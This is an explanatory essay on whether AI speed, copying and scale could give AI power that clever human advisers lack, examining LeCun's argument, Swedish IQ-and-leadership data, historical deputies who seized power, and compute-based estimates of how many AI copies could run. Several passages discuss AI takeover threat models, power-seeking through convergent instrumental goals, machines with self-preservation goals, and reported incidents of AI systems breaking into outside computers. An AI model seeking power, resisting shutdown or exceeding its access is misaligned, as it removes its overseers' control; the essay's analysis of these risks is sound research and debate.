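# Do Speed, Copying and Scale Give AI a Power That Clever People Lack?

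## The argument that the cleverest people do not rule

The adviser comparison is the argument that cleverness will not put an artificial intelligence (AI) in charge, even one far cleverer than any human, because it does not put people in charge. Presidents, generals and company heads employ people cleverer than themselves, and those people go on taking orders.

The argument's best-known proponent is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have since become deeply worried about where the technology leads. LeCun thinks they are mistaken, and the adviser comparison is one of the reasons he regularly gives. Critics of the argument reply that software differs from a human adviser, for one thing because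 many copies of it can run at once. Whether that reply succeeds depends on exactly what LeCun and others who make the argument have claimed.

### LeCun's clever staff member

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made an early version of this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. Their case is mostly about motives. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it comes from natural selection, which favoured creatures that tried to survive. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this view they have no survival instinct or desire for rank.

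Zador and LeCun offer as evidence elephants and orangutans, both among the cleverest animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear pecking order. Female orangutans live largely alone and do not seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suggest that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They discuss humans in only one sentence, claiming that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest.

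By 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had made that sentence central to the argument. In what became known as his "apex species" post, he defined the apex species as the one that sets the overall agenda, whether or not it is the smartest, and predicted that humans would keep that place. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* also reports that LeCun had no doubt AI would one day be more intelligent than humans in every domain that humans can handle. Unlike sceptics who think the machines will never get that good, he means his argument to hold even if they do. He wrote that engineers will design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

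In other posts, which Futurism reported, LeCun makes the comparison outright. He says that people who run governments, companies and armies often rely on subordinates cleverer than themselves, "individually or collectively", and asks why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. "Collectively" covers cases such as a minister in charge of a department that knows far more than any minister could, so pointing out that AI comes in large numbers is not enough to refute him.

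LeCun's most quoted example is Albert Einstein. As Gizmodo and Business Insider both reported, LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, and that if it did, Einstein and other scientists would have been in power. Israel's government did offer Einstein the country's presidency, a largely ceremonial post, in 1952, and he turned it down. His refusal fits LeCun's point about desire very well, but it is almost no evidence of how Einstein would have fared had he sought real power.

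In January 2024, LeCun told an interviewer for TIME that the smartest people are not the chiefs. The interviewer replied that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power. When LeCun brought up the orangutans, the interviewer said that this is why humans dominate the planet and orangutans do not. LeCun replied that people will set the goals of AI systems and would be foolish to include domination among them, and that nobody would buy such a product anyway. If someone built one deliberately, he said, smarter and well-behaved AIs would take it down, much as police and armies deal with criminals.

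LeCun's last answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If the smarter AI can be relied on to beat the other one, then intelligence does bring power, at least in a fight between machines, and he needs to explain why it would bring none in a fight with people. He could say that the good AIs would win through numbers and public backing, as the police mostly do, but the word he used was "smarter".

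His picture of daily life with these systems raises a similar difficulty. He expects everyone to have AI assistants at all times, and to read and learn everything through them. A human adviser who controlled everything a ruler read would have more power than an ordinary member of staff.

### Why physicists do not run the world

On 16 May 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster known for long interviews with AI researchers, put forward a version of the argument that doesn't involve animals. In a conversation, he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the objection, since his definition makes intelligence another word for power and Stalin the cleverest man in history. Skill with abstract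 ideas is closer to what people picture when they imagine a superhuman AI, but the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of that skill. Patel points out that physicists don't run the world, and he suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this sort of ability than with height.

Patel's main addition to LeCun's argument is an account of where power does come from. He says a leader's power rests on trust and on authority, meaning that other people accept the leader's orders. An American president can move armies and budgets because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and that government gives the president a great deal of authority. Patel thinks board games mislead us about power. The better strategist wins at Go because the stones stay where the player puts them, but a leader needs soldiers and tax officials who are willing to follow orders.

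He does not claim that an AI could never have political talent. Whatever skills and drives Trump has, a digital mind could in principle have too. His point is about how AI is improving at present, which is through training on particular tasks of economic value, such as writing software, and he sees no strong link between getting better at those and gaining power. (About large groups of AIs, such as automated companies, he is much less relaxed.)

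Others have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet, and they object to treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. The argument was still current in October 2026, when Narayanan appeared on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast, in an episode titled *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

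LeCun's observation and Patel's explanation make a stronger argument together. Leaders can command people who outdo them in every specialism because officials, soldiers and bankers accept their orders. An adviser does not win that acceptance just by being right more often. An AI could therefore surpass its owners at everything, as LeCun expects, and still have only an adviser's power.

The human record proves less than it seems to. Exceptionally clever people are rare, so most rulers will come from the rest of the population even if cleverness helps enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in the cleverest thousandth of the population had fifty times anyone else's chance of ruling. That group would still fill only about one top post in twenty. LeCun could therefore correctly say that the smartest are not the chiefs, even if cleverness gave people that large an advantage.

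A second objection is that all the evidence comes from differences between humans. A weak link between cleverness and power within that range is poor evidence about a machine far outside it, and LeCun's own concession puts future AI far outside it. Patel's account of authority holds up better against both objections, and is the part of the argument a critic most needs to answer, because it describes how power works and does not depend on a count of who holds it.

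### LeCun's position in late 2026

LeCun has since left Meta. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and professor at New York University. His conclusion has not changed, and in an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the year's incidents of AI systems breaking into outside computers on bad design by their makers (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

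He now stresses somewhat different reasons. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that LeCun, at an event in Seoul on 12 October, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, they reproduce knowledge that people have already built up. He expects gradual progress in many fields, so that no AI with superhuman powers could appear suddenly. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach.

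The argument that AI is "not smart enough" to take control is different from the adviser comparison, though LeCun can hold both without contradicting himself. Someone who feels safe because of the first argument ought to feel less safe with each improvement in AI, and the exception for mathematics and software is already a big one. The adviser comparison doesn't depend on how capable AI is, so evidence that AI has become more capable than LeCun thinks would damage only his claim about present systems.

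### Wanting power and being able to get it

The adviser comparison contains two claims that people who use it seldom separate. The first is that a clever being need not want power, and the second is that cleverness would not be enough to get it. LeCun's examples of orangutans and Einstein are almost entirely about the first claim, while Patel's examples of presidents and physicists are about the second.

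The standard reply to the point about wanting power is that power is useful for almost any goal. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, wrote that he knew of nobody who was worried about a malevolent machine. The worry is about what researchers call convergent instrumental goals, which are things useful to have whatever else one wants, such as money, computers and not being switched off. A system whose only aim was to cure a disease would get further with more laboratories and with nobody able to interrupt it, so it would have a reason to seek control even without an instinct for rank. Muehlhauser cites the AI scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system pursuing an objective that leaves out some of what people care about will often push the omitted things to extremes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*,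 reported that Bengio fears machines with "preservation goals" of their own. LeCun's answer, in the 2023 TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, is to build in guardrails so that the system, by construction, cannot produce an output that violates them. He thinks this is somewhat like writing laws for people, though he acknowledged that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system. This dispute is about how goals arise in machines and how far engineers can control them, which is a separate question from ability, and what follows concerns only ability.

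Suppose an AI does pursue power, because of a flaw in its training or because a person told it to. If the adviser comparison holds, the AI will be stuck, like an ambitious chief of staff whose colleagues all answer to somebody else. But ambitious subordinates have sometimes taken power. Stalin rose through what had looked like an office job, as general secretary of the Communist Party, and used the post's control over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their positions. His rise still fits Patel's theory, because he won by getting other people to obey him. The two sides really disagree about whether an AI would have to do the same.

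### Models, copies and compute

One example will illustrate the few technical terms needed to go further. A bakery owner asks a chatbot to find a cheaper flour supplier.

The chatbot runs on a **model**, a trained AI system stored as a file that suitable computers can run. The file consists mainly of **weights**, an enormous list of numbers that hold what the model learned in training. Training a language model means adjusting its weights little by little, using a vast quantity of text, so that it gets better at predicting that text. Further training teaches it to carry out tasks. The text is split into **tokens**, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. For example, "flour" might be one token and "sourdough" two. LeCun told TIME in 2024 that a typical model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which a person would need 170,000 years to read.

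By the time the baker types her question, that training is over. Running the finished model to produce an answer is called **inference**. Her conversation is one **copy**, or instance, of the model, meaning a running session with its own task and working memory. If the butcher next door is using the same chatbot to write a letter to the council, that is a second copy. Both use identical weights, but neither has information about what the other is doing. One group of computers that has loaded the weights can serve many sessions at once, so a second copy does not require a second file.

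So far the chatbot only gives advice. If the baker lets this copy use a web browser and her email to compare prices, write to several mills and place an order, it becomes an **agent**, which uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. If she has one agent negotiate while another checks the contracts, they form a small **agent team**. The order still goes out in her name and on her account.

All of this uses **compute**, the processing capacity of computers, which engineers often count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training a leading model takes a huge amount of compute before any customer can use it. Inference takes far less per token, but every token that every copy reads or writes requires more compute, so a company with a fixed stock of computers can serve only a limited number of bakers at once.

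## What limits a clever adviser, and what would lift each limit

LeCun and Patel both base their claim that the cleverest people seldom rule on general observation. Swedish records are good enough to check it. For decades Sweden's military tested nearly every young man, usually at eighteen, and economists have matched the scores to lists of those who later won elections or ran companies.

### Test scores of politicians and chief executives

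Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, followed everyone who stood for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. They had test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. Mayors scored on average 0.68 standard deviations above the population and members of parliament (MPs) 0.84, or roughly 110 and 113 on an IQ scale (15 points per standard deviation). The average MP would therefore outscore about four men in five. Scores rose at every step from failed candidate to councillor to mayor to MP. Elected politicians also outscored their own brothers, by 70% as much as they outscored the population, so family background explains rather little of the difference. Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues found a similar order in Finland, where candidates scored higher than the public and winners scored higher still.

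So cleverness does help people into office. But LeCun is still right in a narrower sense, because the Swedish parliament takes advice from people who score higher, on average, than its members. On the military's nine-point scale, Swedish MPs averaged 6.4 in 2011, lawyers and judges 6.8, academic economists 7.0 and doctors 7.4. Psychologists also gave a separate leadership score after an interview. The economists did worse than MPs on it, but the doctors did about as well, and most of them presumably preferred medicine to politics.

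Business looks much the same. In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the military data to compare 26,000 chief executives with 1.3 million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) outscored 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% on the psychologists' rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability, and was taller than 74%. That rating predicted who would become a chief executive nearly twice as strongly as cognitive ability did, and a centimetre of height counted about as much as one IQ point. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief. For every large-company chief, over a hundred of those men were managers who never got the top job. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching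 the top.

Studies disagree about whether the link between ability and pay fades among top earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found among 59,000 Swedish men that ability rises with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then stays flat, with the top 1% scoring slightly worse than the earners just below them. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, made a similar comparison for more than 330,000 Finnish men and found no plateau. The link grew steeper near the top, and Terviö could not explain why the two countries differed. Cowen (2024), in *IQ matters more at the very top*, quoted the abstract of a later paper by Terviö and two colleagues, which found the Finnish pattern in Norway too. Pay is only a rough stand-in for power, and a plateau that appears in Sweden but not in Finland or Norway is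 weak support for a general rule.

A leader might also be too clever to appeal to other people. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that leaders need to be clever enough that rivals cannot easily show them up, but close enough to their followers in intelligence to be understood. He calculated that the ideal level is about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the idea on 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, whose bosses, peers and subordinates rated how they led. For eight of the ten leadership styles that people associate with effective leaders, ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

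This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers had IQ scores for only 171 of the managers. The average was 111, ZME Science reported, so probably no more than a couple of dozen managers scored above 130, and the downward half of the curve depends heavily on them. The ratings also measured what colleagues thought of a manager, which is different from how much power the manager had. Antonakis and colleagues mention a finding that separates the two. The most intellectually brilliant American presidents performed better in office, but they had won election by the narrowest margins.

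Simonton's theory also assumes that very clever leaders will not simplify what they say, because simplifying would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. That might be true of a professor in a board meeting, but a chatbot can explain the same plan to each director separately, at whatever level that director prefers.

### Why the human range is a poor guide

Professional basketball shows why we shouldn't read too much into such weak links. Among players in the top league, height is a fairly weak predictor of who will be the star. Height still matters in basketball, since the league has already turned away nearly everyone of ordinary height.

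Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose ability and success have a correlation of 0.5 across a whole population. (A correlation of 0 means no linear link, and 1 means a perfect one.) In a group whose ability varies only half as much, the correlation drops to about 0.28, even though an extra point of ability helps each person as much as before. People who compare presidents with physicists are also looking at a group with a narrow range of ability.

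The Swedish scores also stop at 9, which the military gave to the top 4% of men, so a bright engineering student and a future Nobel laureate would get the same mark. The data therefore provide no evidence about human genius, let alone about anything cleverer.

This only removes a piece of evidence. It doesn't show that a far cleverer machine *would* gain power. The obvious example of a large gap in general ability is between humans and chimpanzees, and humans control the fate of chimpanzees almost completely. But a single human in a forest full of chimpanzees would have no power over them. Humans gained their control through numbers, tools, and knowledge that they pass on to each other, all of which a lone adviser is short of.

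### Deputies who took power

Advisers have ruled many times in history, and two of the clearest cases lasted for generations. Some people still turn LeCun's observation into a rule that advisers never rule.

The Merovingian kings of the Franks ruled most of what is now France and part of western Germany. An official called the mayor of the palace ran their household. He managed the royal estates and had a say in who received them, and in time mayors also led the army. From 687 the Carolingian family dominated the post. When the king died in 737, Charles Martel, then mayor, governed without one. Six years later his sons thought it prudent to put a Merovingian back on the throne. One of them, Pepin the Short, later sent envoys to ask the pope whether it was right for a king to have no power. The pope said it was not, and in 751 Pepin sent the last Merovingian king to a monastery and took the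 throne himself.

In medieval Japan, the emperor reigned in Kyoto while a military ruler called the shogun governed in his name from Kamakura. The Hōjō family acted as the shogun's regents from 1203, and within ten years they headed both his main administrative office and the board that supervised his warriors. When the shogun's line died out in 1219, they sent to Kyoto for a toddler of noble birth to fill the post. A retired emperor called for their overthrow in 1221. The Hōjō sent an army, exiled him, and rewarded their followers with land from some 3,000 confiscated estates. They held power until 1333 without ever taking the title of shogun or emperor.

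Pepin and the Hōjō differed from their rivals because they controlled land, soldiers and appointments, and held a position between the ruler and everyone else. They may well have been clever, but so were many of their rivals. They also had families who could continue the work when one man died.

Both cases support Patel's claim that power rests on authority, since Pepin wanted the pope's approval and the Hōjō kept a shogun for show. They also show that a deputy can use somebody else's authority for a very long time. Vassals obeyed orders issued in the shogun's name, whoever had made the decision. But two families are too few to show how often this happens among the many thousands of people who have served rulers, and most mayors of the palace died in that post without becoming king.

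### The four limits

Most advisers, however clever, never come near such a position, and four limits explain much of why. The chief economist in a finance ministry is one example of such an adviser.

A clever adviser can be in only one place at a time. While she is in a meeting about pensions, she can't be in the one about the budget, and if she falls ill, nobody else knows everything she knows.

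Speed also limits a clever adviser. She may avoid some mistakes her colleagues make, but she still reads at roughly human speed and needs to sleep.

The adviser could train a successor, but it would take years to teach what she has learned from twenty years of experience.

Finally, she depends on other people for labour and consent. To audit every regional tax office, she needs several hundred auditors, and she needs the offices to let them in. Each auditor has their own interests and might refuse, leak the plan or do the job badly.

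Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, grouped the ways software might escape such limits under better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Sotala noted that a human takes two or three decades to become productive, while a digital mind can be copied quickly at no cost beyond the hardware to run it. Small differences in speed also matter, since a mind that runs 10% faster than an otherwise equal rival gains more than a month every year.

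Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the idea in his book *Superintelligence*. He distinguished three possible forms of greater-than-human intelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

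The adviser comparison properly covers only one of the three, quality. An AI no cleverer than the chief economist would still be unlike any human adviser so far if it worked a hundred times faster or in a thousand places at once.

The most recent of these lists is in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). It names six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with compute: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory and memorisation, independence from any particular machine, lossless replication, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. Lossless replication here means copying a system's memory along with its code, so that the duplicate has the original's experience as well as its talents.

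Set against the economist's limits, with her need for labour and her need for consent on separate lines, the lists look like this.

| Limit on a human adviser | Sotala | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | Copying | Collective superintelligence | Lossless replication, independence from any one machine |
| One pace | Faster serial and parallel processing | Speed superintelligence | Faster input and output, faster processing |
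| Skills that take years to teach | Transfer of skills | None of the three forms | Sharing of experience, lossless replication |
| Need for other people's labour | Copying, co-operation between copies | Collective superintelligence | Lossless replication |
| Need for other people's consent | None | None | None |

The bottom row is empty because all three lists cover things that help a mind think or work. Sotala uses "co-operation" to mean digital minds co-operating with each other. That could spare an AI from recruiting several hundred auditors, but would not give the AI access to the tax offices. Elsewhere in his book, Bostrom credits a superintelligence with great skill at persuasion, but an AI that relies on persuasion still needs people's consent. Genewein and colleagues explicitly leave aside legal constraints and how an AI would be connected to the physical world.

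The other rows come with conditions. Sotala points out that the available hardware limits how useful copying is, and that sharing skills depends on minds being easy to modify. Designers would also have to achieve perfect co-operation. Half of Sotala's paper concerns uploads, hypothetical human minds running on computers, and a thousand copies of an ambitious person might compete with each other as hard as a thousand strangers would.

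Digital minds might also have disadvantages. Genewein and colleagues mention that brain-like analogue hardware could in principle use less energy. They also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep ideas about the world *because* they take in and pass on information so slowly, which forces them to compress what they know. A machine that can take in a whole library might never need to do this. Training on human writing seems to give models many of our abstractions anyway, though Genewein and colleagues think it unclear whether that is enough. They also insist that even a superintelligence would not be omniscient or omnipotent.

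### A checklist for work and power

The limits and advantages reduce to a short checklist. The amount of work that a group of copies gets done depends on five things:

work = copies × hours × speed × quality × how well their efforts combine

*Copies* is the number running at once, and *hours* is how long each one works. *Speed* is a copy's pace relative to a competent human's. *Quality* is the share of the output that is good enough to use, and for very hard problems it may depend on whether the copies can solve them at all. The last factor is the share of the usable output that remains usable when the pieces have to fit together.

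Power depends on that work, and also on access and authority. *Access* is what the copies can act on directly, such as bank accounts, computers, laboratories or machines. *Authority* is whether people accept their orders.

There is only one copy of the chief economist, and she works at roughly ordinary human speed for perhaps fifty hours a week. Her cleverness improves the quality of her advice but changes none of those limits, and it doesn't give her the minister's authority. This helps explain why cleverness seldom makes people powerful.

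The checklist is a way to organize the evidence. It isn't a law, and nobody has measured all the factors for a real system. Multiplying them still shows how much a single very low factor can reduce the result.

Suppose a shipping company sets 200 copies of a model to work on its contracts. They run day and night for a week (168 hours) at five times a lawyer's pace. Half of what they write is usable, and half of that is wasted because copies duplicate or contradict each other. These invented figures give 200 × 168 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 42,000 hours of legal work, about what a thousand lawyers would do in a forty-hour week.

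If every copy misreads the same clause in the company's standard contract, so that only one draft in a thousand is usable, the total falls to 84 hours, about what two lawyers would manage. Doubling the number of copies would add the equivalent of two more lawyers, but it would also double the number of bad contracts.

Too little access or authority can also prevent good work from having any effect. If the copies write 42,000 hours' worth of excellent drafts but cannot send anything, and the company's directors never open the folder, the company's contracts do not change.

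Multiplication is least reliable for the last two factors, access and authority, because one can partly replace the other. A thief with a bank's passwords can empty the accounts without any authority, and a general can order an attack without access to even a rifle. An AI without authority might therefore still have power, depending largely on how much it could do with access alone.

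## Estimating how many copies could run

The figure of 200 copies in the shipping example was invented. Estimates of how many copies of a leading model could run at once range from about a hundred thousand to several billion. They differ mainly in what counts as a copy and whose computers are included.

### Why training leaves room for many copies

Training a language model on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as having the finished model write one, because the computers have to run the model on the text and then also work out how to adjust every weight. Training on the 10 trillion tokens that LeCun mentioned to TIME therefore takes about as much arithmetic as writing 30 trillion. One copy writing 35 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a chatbot, would need about 27,000 years to write that many.

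Developers finish training in months by spreading the work over tens of thousands of chips, which they can still use afterwards. If training took three months, the same chips could run roughly 100,000 copies. This estimate is somewhat high, because writing uses the chips less efficiently than training does and the copies also have to read. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar earlier estimate of about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, each producing ten words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects the resources used to train a future model to be enough to run millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

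The chips available once training ends also become more numerous and powerful each year. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI trends, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year.

### Karnofsky's estimate from 2022

The best-known estimate of this kind is older than ChatGPT. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published it on his blog, Cold Takes, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagined that around 2036 somebody would build an AI able to do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. He assumed that training it would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other gives

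10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years of work. Whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He wanted to show that AI could threaten humanity without being any cleverer than people, if there were enough of it.

Both inputs are assumptions that Karnofsky adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computing such an AI would need partly from how much a human brain seems to do. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, so with the central figure, the computing used for training could run only a tenth as many copies. But he points out that using all of the report's central assumptions would have given a higher total, at a later date.

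His figure of 300 million years is also about 10,000 times the 27,000 years in the example above. It applies to a system he imagined, with a far larger training run, so it doesn't help estimate how many copies of a present model could run.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, predicts fewer but much faster workers. By the end of 2027, it predicts, a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. The same chips could run more copies at a lower speed, so the number of copies isn't very informative without their speed.

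### Counting the tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI tried a method based on hardware already in use. It estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 produced in a day and divided that by the number a person processes in a working day.

Epoch AI thought that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a unit of measurement. It estimated that chips running a model reach 5–30% of their theoretical capacity, which left around 10^25 FLOP a day. At that rate, Karnofsky's training run would have taken about 270 years. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for businesses that connect to the model directly, the total is 20 trillion tokens a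 day. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

Human output is harder to measure in tokens, because people think far more than they write. Epoch AI used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 achieves as much as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Epoch AI used software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, it would need 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do a person's daily work, and OpenAI's machines could do the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000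 to around 300 million.

Even the median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million. But the estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. The interval is also too wide to be much use for planning, since its top is 750 times its bottom.

An older method divides the computing power of the same hardware by that of a brain, which gives far fewer workers. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, it does nearly 10^20 a day, so 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000.

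The gap arises because the brain method assumes that a machine needs as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses roughly 10^18 FLOP to do a person's day of work on these tasks. The brain method also counts the arithmetic a brain uses to see, move a body and keep working through the night. The token method may underestimate the computing a machine needs, because it leaves out the tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do, and some of those may need much more.

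### Counting the memory

A year later, Epoch AI based its count on memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can feed them data very quickly. The supply of HBM limits how many chips manufacturers can make, and memory also limits how many copies fit on each chip. The chips have to hold one set of weights, which all the copies share, and a working memory for each copy, called the KV cache. This cache is a record of all the text in the copy's session so far, and without it the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

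Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a session with 8,000 tokens of text adds about 0.28 gigabytes. To write the next token, the rack has to read all 500 gigabytes, but one reading serves every session at once. Adding sessions therefore increases total output until there are about 870. Beyond that, the chips are doing arithmetic as fast as they can, so any further session slows the others down. With 25,000 tokens per session, the rack reaches that point at only 130 sessions.

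This matters because agents keep a lot of text in memory. An agent fixing a program has to keep the code, its instructions and everything it has tried so far. Downing (2026), *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read.

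Epoch AI calculated how much text Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. They could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of text per session, but only 500 million with 128,000. If each copy is one session writing 35 tokens a second, that is at most about 570 million copies with the shorter text and 14 million with the longer.

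The newer estimate, which Li and Bye (2026) summarise in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, is for the end of 2027. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips like Nvidia's GB300, one of its most powerful, manufacturers could build. It then multiplies that number by how many agents, such as those in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, each chip could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents for the best models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model.

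The estimate therefore depends heavily on the number of agents each chip can run, which comes partly from tests. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays recorded sessions of real coding agents and adds more of them until the answers come too slowly. On a model meant to represent those behind today's agents, a GB300 could run 57.5 agents at once and Nvidia's older H200 only 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If DeepSeek's model runs at a similar rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. Dividing the range for the best models by that number of chips gives between one and five agents per chip.

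Electricity is another limit. In the same test, the GB300 system supported 61,400 agents per megawatt, or about 16 watts per agent, slightly less than a human brain uses. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would draw 31 gigawatts, not counting extra power for cooling. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are now approaching one gigawatt. If the best models ran on the same chips and power, each agent would use between 180 and 940 watts. Li and Bye warn that building the data centres could take longer than making the chips, so the agents may not be running until some time after the memory is available.

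### A running copy is not yet a worker

Agents can work nights and weekends, so Li and Bye calculate that 33 to 171 million of them would supply as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States, by comparison, has about 100 million knowledge workers. The comparison counts only hours, as Li and Bye say, and hours are just one factor in the checklist.

Quality is a problem even for the newest models. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six of them, including the top two on its capabilities index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. A hundred million agents that fall short of that standard could still do an enormous amount of useful work, but somebody has to choose tasks they can manage and deal with the failures. Li and Bye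 also doubt there will be enough demand for so many agents, and suggest there could be a glut.

A single copy is fairly cheap to run. Epoch AI mentions reports that Apple allows some of its software engineers up to $300 worth of tokens a day. It calculates that this buys about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, including the cost of the text the model has to read. At those rates, an agent that wrote 35 tokens a second without a break would cost about $7.50 an hour with the Anthropic model and $1.50 with Kimi. The amount of work it would do in an hour depends on the task. In the 2025 estimate, GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 for a programming job that would take a person an hour and cost $50 to $100.

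### Customers and researchers want the same chips

The memory estimate covers the whole world's hardware, so no single company could run 171 million agents, and a company that ran as many as it could would have to stop doing nearly everything else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and training. A company with the same share of the chips at the end of 2027, divided the same way, could run about 1.7 to 13 million agents of the best kind. That range happens to include the 7 million that Epoch AI got from tokens in 2025, though it assumes different hardware and better models.

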